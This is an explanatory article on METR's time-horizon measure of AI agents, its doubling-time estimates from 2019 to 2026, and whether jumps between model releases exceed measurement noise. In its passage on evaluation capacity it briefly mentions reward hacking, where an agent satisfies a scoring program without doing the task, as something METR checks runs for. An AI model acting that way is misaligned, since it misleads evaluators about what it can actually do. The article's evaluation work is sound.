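# Do AI agents' measured time horizons grow smoothly or jump from release to release?

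## What is a time horizon, and what would count as a jump?

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI agent can complete by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI agent here is an AI model plus a "scaffold", software that lets the model run commands, read the results and continue over many steps. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. A time horizon of one hour means METR estimates that the agent would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person one hour. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024.

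A doubling time is an average over years, so it doesn't show whether time horizons grew smoothly from release to release or sometimes jumped. The difference matters for AI risk because an agent with goals its developers didn't intend can do more damage if it can carry out longer plans. Steady growth gives developers and governments time to prepare before agents can complete dangerously long tasks, but after a jump they may first encounter that ability in a model already trained or released.

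### From timed tasks to a horizon

The measurement starts with a task suite, a set of automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's original suite had 170 tasks, and METR (2026) introduced an enlarged suite of 228 in January 2026. In a three-second task, the agent picks out which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it writes custom graphics-processor code to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. Each task has to be a coherent piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

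Every task then needs a human completion time. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (the n-th root of the product of n times). Attempt times vary a great deal, and the geometric mean gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. Tasks typically have about four attempts each, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks in the enlarged suite, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

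METR leaves failed attempts out of its human time estimates, which probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are. The people it times are also new to each task. On a handful of issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code, so a one-hour task is closer to an hour's work for a new hire than for an experienced employee. A distortion that was the same for all tasks would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the ratios between releases unchanged, but one confined to long tasks would change those ratios.

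The agent attempts each task several times: about eight in the original paper, six in METR's current procedure. A scoring program marks each run as a pass or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold at roughly human performance. METR then fits a success curve to all of one agent's runs. In the compact form that Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses, the curve is

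p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task with human time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, whatever the value of β. Statisticians call this a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time: the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals β(ln h − ln t), a straight line in ln t. The fitting procedure looks for the h and β under which the observed passes and failures are most probable. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

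Suppose a hypothetical agent, A, passes 48 of 60 runs on 15-minute tasks, 30 of 60 on one-hour tasks and 12 of 60 on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. Each fourfold increase in the time a task takes a human divides the odds by four, so β is 1, and the curve crosses 50% at one hour. A second hypothetical agent, B, has the same slope and a horizon of two hours.

| Human time of the task | 15 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 16 h |
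|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (horizon 1 h) | 80% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| Agent B (horizon 2 h) | 89% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 11% |

Agent B's horizon is twice as long as Agent A's, but its success rate is at most about 17 percentage points higher at any task length. The same curves give horizons at other success rates. Agent A's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

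The time a task takes humans captures only part of what makes it hard for an agent, so a 50% success rate at a given task length can average tasks the agent reliably passes with tasks it reliably fails. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either passed every run or failed every run, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and the fitted curve gave the right probability for each task.

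For the same reason, the curve doesn't show how an agent's risk of going wrong changes during a single run. Zhao proves that, for slopes β below 1, the same falling curve is compatible with a risk per minute that rises, stays constant or falls as the task proceeds, because differences between tasks of equal length can produce the same shape. Repeated runs of one task can distinguish these cases, but only under further assumptions, for instance that the runs are independent.

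### What a horizon does not measure

METR describes the time horizon of AI agents as the amount of "serial human labor they can replace with a 50% success rate". The hours on METR's chart are how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, shows how far a measured time horizon can differ from the time an agent works before stopping. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. In the study, the median stretch of work before Claude Code stopped lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand exceeded roughly 42 minutes. A stretch can end because the user interrupts or the agent pauses to ask a question, so the usage figures cannot confirm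 or refute METR's estimate.

A time horizon also depends on the kind of work. When METR applied its method outside software, it found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight.

### Exponential growth and the expected step

If horizons double every D days, a model released d days after some starting date should have a horizon of

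H(d) = H₀ × 2^(d/D)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. Taking logarithms gives log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + d/D, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the rise from one hour to two takes up as much room as the rise from eight to sixteen. Exponential growth therefore looks straight on METR's chart, and growth with a shrinking doubling time curves upward.

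METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate individual horizons, so the straight-line trend is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method.

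The same equation gives the step to expect between two releases. The ratio of the later horizon to the earlier one should be

expected step = 2^(days between them / doubling time)

If time horizons double every four months, a model released two months after its predecessor should have a horizon about 1.4 times as long (2^(2/4)), and one released six months after should have a horizon about 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4)). If they double every seven months, the factors are about 1.2 and 1.8. Whether a measured 2.8-fold increase is surprising therefore depends on the time between releases and the assumed trend.

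The record series therefore rises in steps even when the underlying progress is perfectly smooth. A record release is a model whose measured horizon exceeds that of every earlier release. The record stays flat between these releases while developers keep improving models that nobody outside has measured, then rises all at once on the day of the next one. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in its usage study. The longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within about three months, smoothly across several model releases. Anthropic argued that if the models' capability alone had determined those lengths, they should have jumped sharply at each launch. Users' growing trust and improvements to the product probably contributed.

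The older dispute about how abruptly AI will advance is also about the size and frequency of steps. *continuous takeoff is a bad name*, a forum post on the disagreement between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, describes each man's view as a random sequence of discrete advances, which are rare and large for Yudkowsky and frequent and small for Christiano. A chart of AI progress would show steps under either view.

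Gaps in the measurements make the steps even larger. METR does not evaluate every model. Its page, as last updated in May 2026, listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If METR skips a model that would have set a record, the step to the next measured record includes the progress of two releases.

### Four things called a jump

People use "jump" for at least four different patterns. The residual, which is the ratio of a release's measured horizon to the horizon the trend predicts for its date, helps distinguish them. A residual of 1 means the measured horizon equals the predicted one.

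In the first row of this invented data, the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months. Each later row shows a different real or apparent departure from that trend.

| | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
| One release far above the line | 1 h | 2 h | 8 h | 8 h | 16 h |
| Level shift | 1 h | 2 h | 8 h | 16 h | 32 h |
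| Bend | 1 h | 2 h | 8 h | 32 h | 128 h |
| Long gap | 1 h | 2 h | no release | 8 h | 16 h |

One release can lie far above the trend line while later releases fall back onto it. The model may be unusually good, or its measurement may have come out high, since METR's error bars have historically reached about a factor of two in each direction. A level shift is a one-off rise that lasts, with growth continuing at the old rate along a higher, parallel line. In that row of the table, every later release has a residual of 2. A bend is a lasting change in the growth rate without a sudden rise in level. In the table, the doubling time drops from six months to three after month 6, and the residuals grow from 2 to 4 to 8. The long gap produces a fourfold step between neighbouring releases, as large as any in the table, but the trend is unchanged and every residual is 1.

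At month 12 the single high release, the level shift and the bend all look the same: a horizon of eight hours where the trend predicted four. Only later releases separate them. Statisticians who study the effect of a known event, such as a school closure, on a series of measurements use a formula that estimates a level shift and a bend side by side. *Segmented regression*, as *The performance of interrupted time series designs* sets it out, would read as follows for time horizons:

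log₂ H = b₀ + b₁T + b₂X + b₃TX + error

T is the time since the suspected change, and X is 0 before the change and 1 after it. b₁ is the old growth rate, b₂ is the level shift in doublings, and b₃ is the change in the growth rate. The method requires at least two measurements on each side of the change, because a single point has no slope, but two are far too few for a reliable answer when the measurements are noisy. It also requires the date of the change. The date of a school closure is on record, but someone who looks for a jump in time horizons usually picks the date after seeing the data, which makes it easier to mistake a run of high measurements for a change.

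One can also express a departure from the trend as time. A release with a residual of 2 is one doubling time early, which is six months in the table. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a survey of abrupt advances in the history of technology, measures discontinuities by how many years early the progress came. It calls a discontinuity moderate if 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate arrive at once. Ten years at a seven-month doubling time is about 17 doublings, a factor of more than 100,000, so that threshold is far too high for a debate about factors of two or three. The unit is still useful because it shows how much less warning people get when there is a jump.

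One apparent jump in the survey also turned out to be the start of a change in the growth rate. The Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, stood far above the earlier trend in the height of structures, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* treats the change in growth rate as the more basic event. Someone who had seen only that pyramid could not have known that the rate had changed.

A bend in the trend changes forecasts much more than a level shift does. Kwa and colleagues started from OpenAI's model o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, and asked when models would reach 167 hours, or one month of human working time. That is about eight doublings away, which takes 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. If all horizons were really half as long as measured, the date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years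 later. A level shift that doubled every horizon would bring the date forward by 0.6 years, and a bend that halved the doubling time would bring it forward by 2.4 years.

By the time of the apparent speed-up of 2024, developers had begun to use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what led to success, to train models to take many steps towards a goal. Kwa and colleagues thought this would probably raise the growth rate, but that it might instead give a one-time boost from the easiest gains, followed by slower growth. A boost spread over a year or two of releases would look like a bend in the trend until it ended.

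## What do the measurements from 2019 to 2026 show?

METR's chart starts with OpenAI's language model GPT-2 (released in February 2019), which had a time horizon of two seconds. GPT-3 (May 2020) reached 9 seconds, GPT-3.5 (March 2022) 36 seconds and GPT-4 (March 2023) about five minutes. At the 207-day doubling time in METR's original paper, the horizon should have grown by a factor of about 5 from GPT-2 to GPT-3, 9 from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, and 3 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The measured factors are about 4.5, 4 and 9. The straight line through those years therefore averages a slow stretch between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and a fast one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These oldest points are also uncertain, because OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Kwa and colleagues tested the closest substitutes and plotted them at the originals' release dates.

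The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 grew as METR added models. The paper's first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), left out the very short tasks and found that the growth rates for 2023–2025 and for the whole period since 2019 agreed to within 11%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came out a month later, and the current version of the paper, which includes it, reports growth since 2023 about 20% above the long-run rate. Kwa and colleagues also found a doubling time of 143 days for the 2024 models alone. o3 lay above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about six times in a thousand if the trend had not changed.

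METR kept adding models through 2025, and the record rose in mostly small steps: 94 minutes for o3 in April, 109 for xAI's Grok 4 in July, 114 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 138 for GPT-5 in August, and 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then reached 289 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the model's horizon by the stricter 80% standard was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

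In January 2026 METR replaced its first task suite (TH1) with a larger one (TH1.1) and re-estimated some of the older models. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the regularization, a setting that restrains the fitted success curves. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which had been about 14.5 hours since February, fell to about 12 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives the lower figure in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR added GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

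METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. A separate METR report that month, on the pace of development at Anthropic, relied on test scores rather than time horizons, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The horizons in the following table predate the November update.

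Confidence intervals are in brackets. A dagger (†) marks values from after the correction of 3 March 2026, and all other values predate it. A dash means METR's January 2026 comparison has no estimate for the model on that suite.

| Model | Released | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November version | 6 Nov 2023 | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
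| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) |
| Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | 109 min (48–235) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 114 min (56–215) | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 122 min (59–252) | – |
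| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | 173 min (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | – | about 6 h† |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | – | about 12 h (5–66 h)† |

Two models from 2024 help fill the long gap after GPT-4. On TH1.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and o1 (December 2024) had one of about 40 minutes. Some later models set no record. Claude Opus 4 had a shorter horizon than o3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a shorter one than GPT-5.

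### Three doubling times from one series

METR fits its trend to record releases and gives a doubling time for each of three periods, which start in different years. For each TH1.1 doubling time, the last two columns of this table show the yearly growth it implies and the number of record releases used to estimate it.

| Releases since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year | Record releases |
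|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 14 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold | 11 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | about 9 |

The 2019 figure for TH1.1 combines new estimates with old ones from TH1. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a different scaffold, and some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. METR kept the TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 days on TH1.1, mainly because the tasks had changed.

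The differences between the rows come from the starting year alone. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on TH1.1 grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, it grew from about 5 minutes to the same 320, which is six doublings in 560 days, or one every 93 days. The starting horizons are nearly equal, but the second calculation leaves out 14 months in which the record hardly moved. METR's fitted lines use all the record releases rather than just the first and last, so they give somewhat different figures, but the flat stretch affects them in the same way.

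Measuring from a later starting date doesn't always give a shorter doubling time. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon doubled every 113 days on average. METR's doubling time for the period since 2024 is shorter, at 89 days, but that period includes the steep climb from GPT-4o to o1 in the second half of 2024. A forecaster who uses 89 days as the current doubling time is extrapolating partly from those few months.

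The estimated doubling time depends much more on the start date than on other choices in the analysis. Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts it by 55%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

About nine releases have set records since 2024, so one or two unusual models can also noticeably change the trend line's slope. METR's table gives a confidence interval for the 131-day figure but none for the 89-day one. More models have become available since January, and Nguyen and Fithian could use data on 26 AI agents by October 2026, but a trend fitted only to records excludes agents that didn't set one.

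### Observed and expected steps

The 131-day figure is the most useful for judging single steps, because it comes entirely from TH1.1 and has a confidence interval. The comparison below uses it in the formula for the expected step. Each entry is the later model's horizon divided by the earlier model's.

| Step | Days between | Expected at 131 days | Observed, TH1.1 | Observed, TH1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
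| GPT-4 to its November version | 237 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 1.3 | about 2.0† | – |

In the January values, o3 stands out among the 2025 releases. It came out 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with twice the horizon, a level the trend would have reached about twelve weeks after o3's release. The horizon then rose by almost exactly the expected factor with GPT-5, and by less than expected with Claude Opus 4.5.

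Relative to a 131-day trend drawn through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 both have residuals of 1.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 has a residual of about 1.3. Before any allowance for noise, the year looks like an early gain over the trend that later shrank. In a bend the residuals would have kept growing, and in a level shift they would have stayed at 1.5.

The assumed doubling time changes how unusual each step looks, but not how the steps rank. At an 89-day doubling time, the expected factors for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 1.5, 2.4 and 2.3. o3 is still above expectation, and the other two fall well short. At 196 days, the expected factors are 1.2, 1.5 and 1.5, so o3 is far above expectation, GPT-5 is slightly above and Claude Opus 4.5 matches it.

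The ranking of the steps by size depends on the task suite. On TH1, the step to Claude Opus 4.5 was the largest of the three at 2.1, and the step from o3 to GPT-5 was smaller than expected. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore showed the largest jump in December 2025, but by January 2026 o3 did, because METR had changed some of the tasks and the software that ran them. The models were the same, which is a strong reason not to read any one of these steps as a sudden advance in AI.

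The record series also mixes developers. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days apart, so the expected step between them is a factor of 1.03, but on TH1 the horizon rose by a factor of 1.7. Almost all of that rise must come from the difference between the two companies' models and from measurement error, rather than from progress made during those five days. When two leading developers release models within days of each other, a gap between the models appears in the record as a sudden rise only if the weaker one comes out first.

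Comparing each company's models with their own predecessors removes this effect. Anthropic's progress in 2025 was close to smooth. Its horizon on TH1.1 rose by a factor of 1.7 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, where the 131-day trend predicts 1.6, and by a factor of 3.2 from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, where the trend predicts 2.7. OpenAI's progress was less even. Its horizon tripled in the 132 days from o1 to o3, where the trend predicts a doubling, and the next increase, to GPT-5, was ordinary. o3 therefore looks high compared with both Anthropic's best model and OpenAI's own models.

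Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern as o3. On the corrected values, its horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, released eight weeks earlier, while the trend predicts an increase of 1.3 times over that period. But its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the lower end is below the central estimate for GPT-5.2.

### What the missing models do to the steps

METR skips some models because its capacity is limited. A measurement involves about a thousand runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but METR says the process usually takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks and people have to check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. METR prioritizes models whose horizons it needs to assess the risks of autonomous AI, and it publishes an estimate only once the model is public and METR is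 confident in the estimate.

Steps in the record look larger when fewer models are measured. On the TH1 task suite, METR had measured Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 between o3 and GPT-5, so the record rose in three steps, by factors of 1.16, 1.05 and 1.21. In January 2026, METR had no estimates for Grok 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 on the newer suite, TH1.1, so the record rose from o3 to GPT-5 in one step, by a factor of 1.8. Part of that difference comes from the new tasks, because a single step from o3 to GPT-5 on the old ones would have been a factor of 1.5.

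Dividing each observed step by the expected one corrects for the extra time but can still assign a gain to the wrong model. If METR had never measured o3, Claude Opus 4 would have held the TH1.1 record before GPT-5. The step from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5 was a factor of 2.1 in 77 days, compared with the 1.5 the trend predicts. GPT-5 would have looked like the exceptional release of 2025, although its step from o3 was ordinary.

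At the start of September 2026, METR's page still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are the next models in Anthropic's and OpenAI's main lines, and their horizons would help to show whether Claude Opus 4.6's was a single high point, a level shift or the start of a bend in the trend. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is a poor substitute because it is near the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

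Others have filled the gap by calculation. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score and is produced by the research group Epoch AI. Among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of such an index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam objects that such figures greatly overstate what AI agents can do in real research. They are also limited as evidence about the shape of the trend. The calculation assumes that horizons and index scores keep rising together, so an estimated horizon can jump only if the index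 does.

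## How large must the gap between two releases be to exceed the noise?

In 2025, most record-setting releases had a time horizon 1.5 to 2 times that of the previous record holder. METR's error bars on a single model's horizon extend about a factor of two in each direction. Some of these steps may still be larger than the noise, because two models that attempted the same tasks share part of their error, which makes the ratio between their horizons more certain than their separate error bars suggest.

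### What the intervals describe

METR computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which redraws samples from the existing data to estimate how much a result would vary. The tasks fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. In each round, a program draws 80 families at random with replacement, so some families come up several times and a little over a third don't come up. It then draws tasks from each selected family and the agent's runs on each task in the same way, fits a new success curve, and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 rounds. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

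METR's first interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains that 2.5% of the time, the procedure would have drawn harder tasks by chance and given an estimate below 1 hour 49 minutes. The note's author has "no idea" whether the true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The interval therefore shows the spread to expect if METR built a new task suite of the same kind, which makes it too wide for judging a rerun of the same model on the same tasks. But it leaves out other sources of error, because the bootstrap treats the human times as exact and the shape of the success curve as known. METR estimated in a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions that one timed attempt in five misses a task's true length by more than a factor of about three. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curves moved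 some horizons outside METR's intervals.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Tasks that take humans equally long can differ widely in difficulty for AI models. If a suite happens to contain easy ones, every model's horizon comes out too high, and Kwa and colleagues report that the errors are "highly correlated between models" for this reason. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam. A candidate's lead of 60% to 50% over another is stronger evidence if both sat the same exam than if they sat it in different years, because one year's questions may have been easier.

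Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error of the difference between two scores, which is the typical size of its chance error:

SE(B − A) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and ρ is the correlation between the models' results across tasks. When ρ is zero, testing both models on the same tasks does not reduce the error of the difference. The more closely the models match in which tasks they fail, the smaller that error is.

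Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks once each. Model A passes 50 and model B passes 60. Their separate 95% intervals, about 40–60% and 50–70%, overlap. Whether B's lead exceeds the noise depends on which tasks each model passed.

| Tasks only B passed | Tasks only A passed | Standard error of B's lead | 95% interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.0 points | 4 to 16 points |
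| 15 | 5 | 4.4 points | 1 to 19 points |
| 30 | 20 | 7.0 points | −4 to 24 points |

In the first row, B passes every task A passes and ten more, which would be unlikely if the two models were equally capable. In the last row, the correlation is zero and each model passes many tasks that the other fails, so the ten-point lead could easily be luck.

METR encountered a real example when it moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. On the first task suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes (49–171) with Vivaria and 78 minutes (39–150) with Inspect. The intervals are almost the same, but METR reports that o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria in a task-by-task comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizons were further apart, at 122 and 164 minutes, but its scores did not differ significantly. On the enlarged suite, o3's horizons were 116 and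 119 minutes, so even a significant task-by-task difference can disappear when the tasks change.

METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals don't give the error of a ratio between two horizons. A direct calculation would draw one set of tasks per round, estimate both models' horizons from it and record the ratio. Applying Miller's formula to the logarithms of the horizons is a rough substitute. The last three columns of this table show how large a ratio would have to be to differ significantly from 1, for three assumed correlations between the two models' errors. These thresholds are calculated from the TH1.1 intervals, which are treated as symmetric on a logarithmic scale.

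| Step | Observed ratio | Expected at 131 days | Needed at ρ = 0 | Needed at ρ = 0.5 | Needed at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

If the errors were independent, none of the three steps between neighbouring records would be significant. At a correlation of 0.5, only the step to o3 would be. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 is not significant even at 0.8, but the gap between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months later, is significant at all three correlations (0, 0.5 and 0.8).

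A jump has to meet a higher standard than an improvement, because the later model should be better anyway. The number to compare with the threshold is the observed ratio of time horizons divided by the expected ratio. For o3 it is about 1.5, which exceeds the threshold only at the highest of the three correlations. For the other steps it is 1 or less.

The correlation between the errors in two models' horizons is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models complete. Part of that arises because long tasks are harder for every model, which the success curve already takes into account, so the errors in the horizons may be less correlated. But neighbouring leading models probably resemble each other more than the average pair does. In its January note, METR describes the error bars for comparisons as only "a bit smaller". By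 Miller's formula, the ratio of two equally uncertain horizons is as uncertain as either one when the correlation is 0.5, so METR's description suggests a correlation slightly above 0.5.

With error bars of a factor of two, a model would need nearly twice its predecessor's horizon before we could be confident that it is better. To count as a jump, it would need nearly twice the horizon that the trend predicts for its release date, which means reaching that horizon almost one doubling time early. METR sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

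### Why more runs don't help much

METR runs each model six times on each of 228 tasks, which gives more than a thousand results per model. These contain far less information than a thousand results on different tasks would, because repeated runs of one task all give the same result in 83% of cases.

To see how little the repeats add, take the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, which METR found to split about equally into always passed, always failed and mixed. Assume that GPT-5's chance of success on each mixed task is 50%. The variance of a single result is then 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from differences between tasks and 1/12 from chance within them. Repeating the runs reduces only the second part. With n tasks and K runs on each, Miller's method gives

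variance of the average success rate = (1/6 + 1/(12K)) / n

Doubling the number of tasks halves the variance, while going from one run per task to six reduces it by 28%, and even infinitely many runs would reduce it by only a third. Six runs on one task give about as much information as single runs on 1.4 tasks. Counting them as six separate tasks would make the error bars half as wide as they should be.

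Related tasks create the same problem on a larger scale. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. METR's bootstrap accounts for this by sampling whole task families first. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the 80 families than to the thousand runs, and only families with tasks near a model's horizon have much effect on its estimate.

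Extra runs can be more useful for comparing two similar models. Wang measured the noise in more than a hundred thousand comparisons and found that when both models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, because most of the differences in difficulty cancel. However, METR already averages over several runs, and those runs usually agree, so there is less randomness to remove. Zhao adds that runs launched in the same batch may agree partly because they share infrastructure, which would make repeated runs even less informative.

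### How far a few tasks can move a horizon

If a model always passes some tasks and always fails others, part of its successor's progress will come from single tasks flipping from failure to success. The average success rate can rise smoothly over many such flips, but the result for any one release depends on which tasks happened to flip.

METR's March note gives examples from the public part of its suite. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0 to 100% on one machine-learning research task, from 25 to 100% on another and from 0 to 83% on a formula-fitting task. When METR removed all 34 public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a handful of eight-hour research tasks. Other models' horizons generally changed by 5–10%.

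The effect of one flip depends on how many tasks are close to the horizon in length. METR fits the success curve so that the weighted number of predicted passes equals the weighted number observed. If the curve's slope stays fixed, all tasks have equal weight, and there are k tasks for every doubling of human time, then shifting the curve one doubling toward longer tasks adds k predicted passes. Each additional task the model passes therefore multiplies its horizon by 2^(1/k).

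This underlies a widely discussed December 2025 criticism of METR's chart. During that year the leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four, but the first suite had only 14 tasks in that range. That is 14 tasks over two doublings, so k is 7. One flipped task would therefore raise a horizon by about 10%, or 19 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. On that suite, o3's horizon was about 1.3 times what the trend predicted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By this estimate, two or three flipped tasks would account for the difference.

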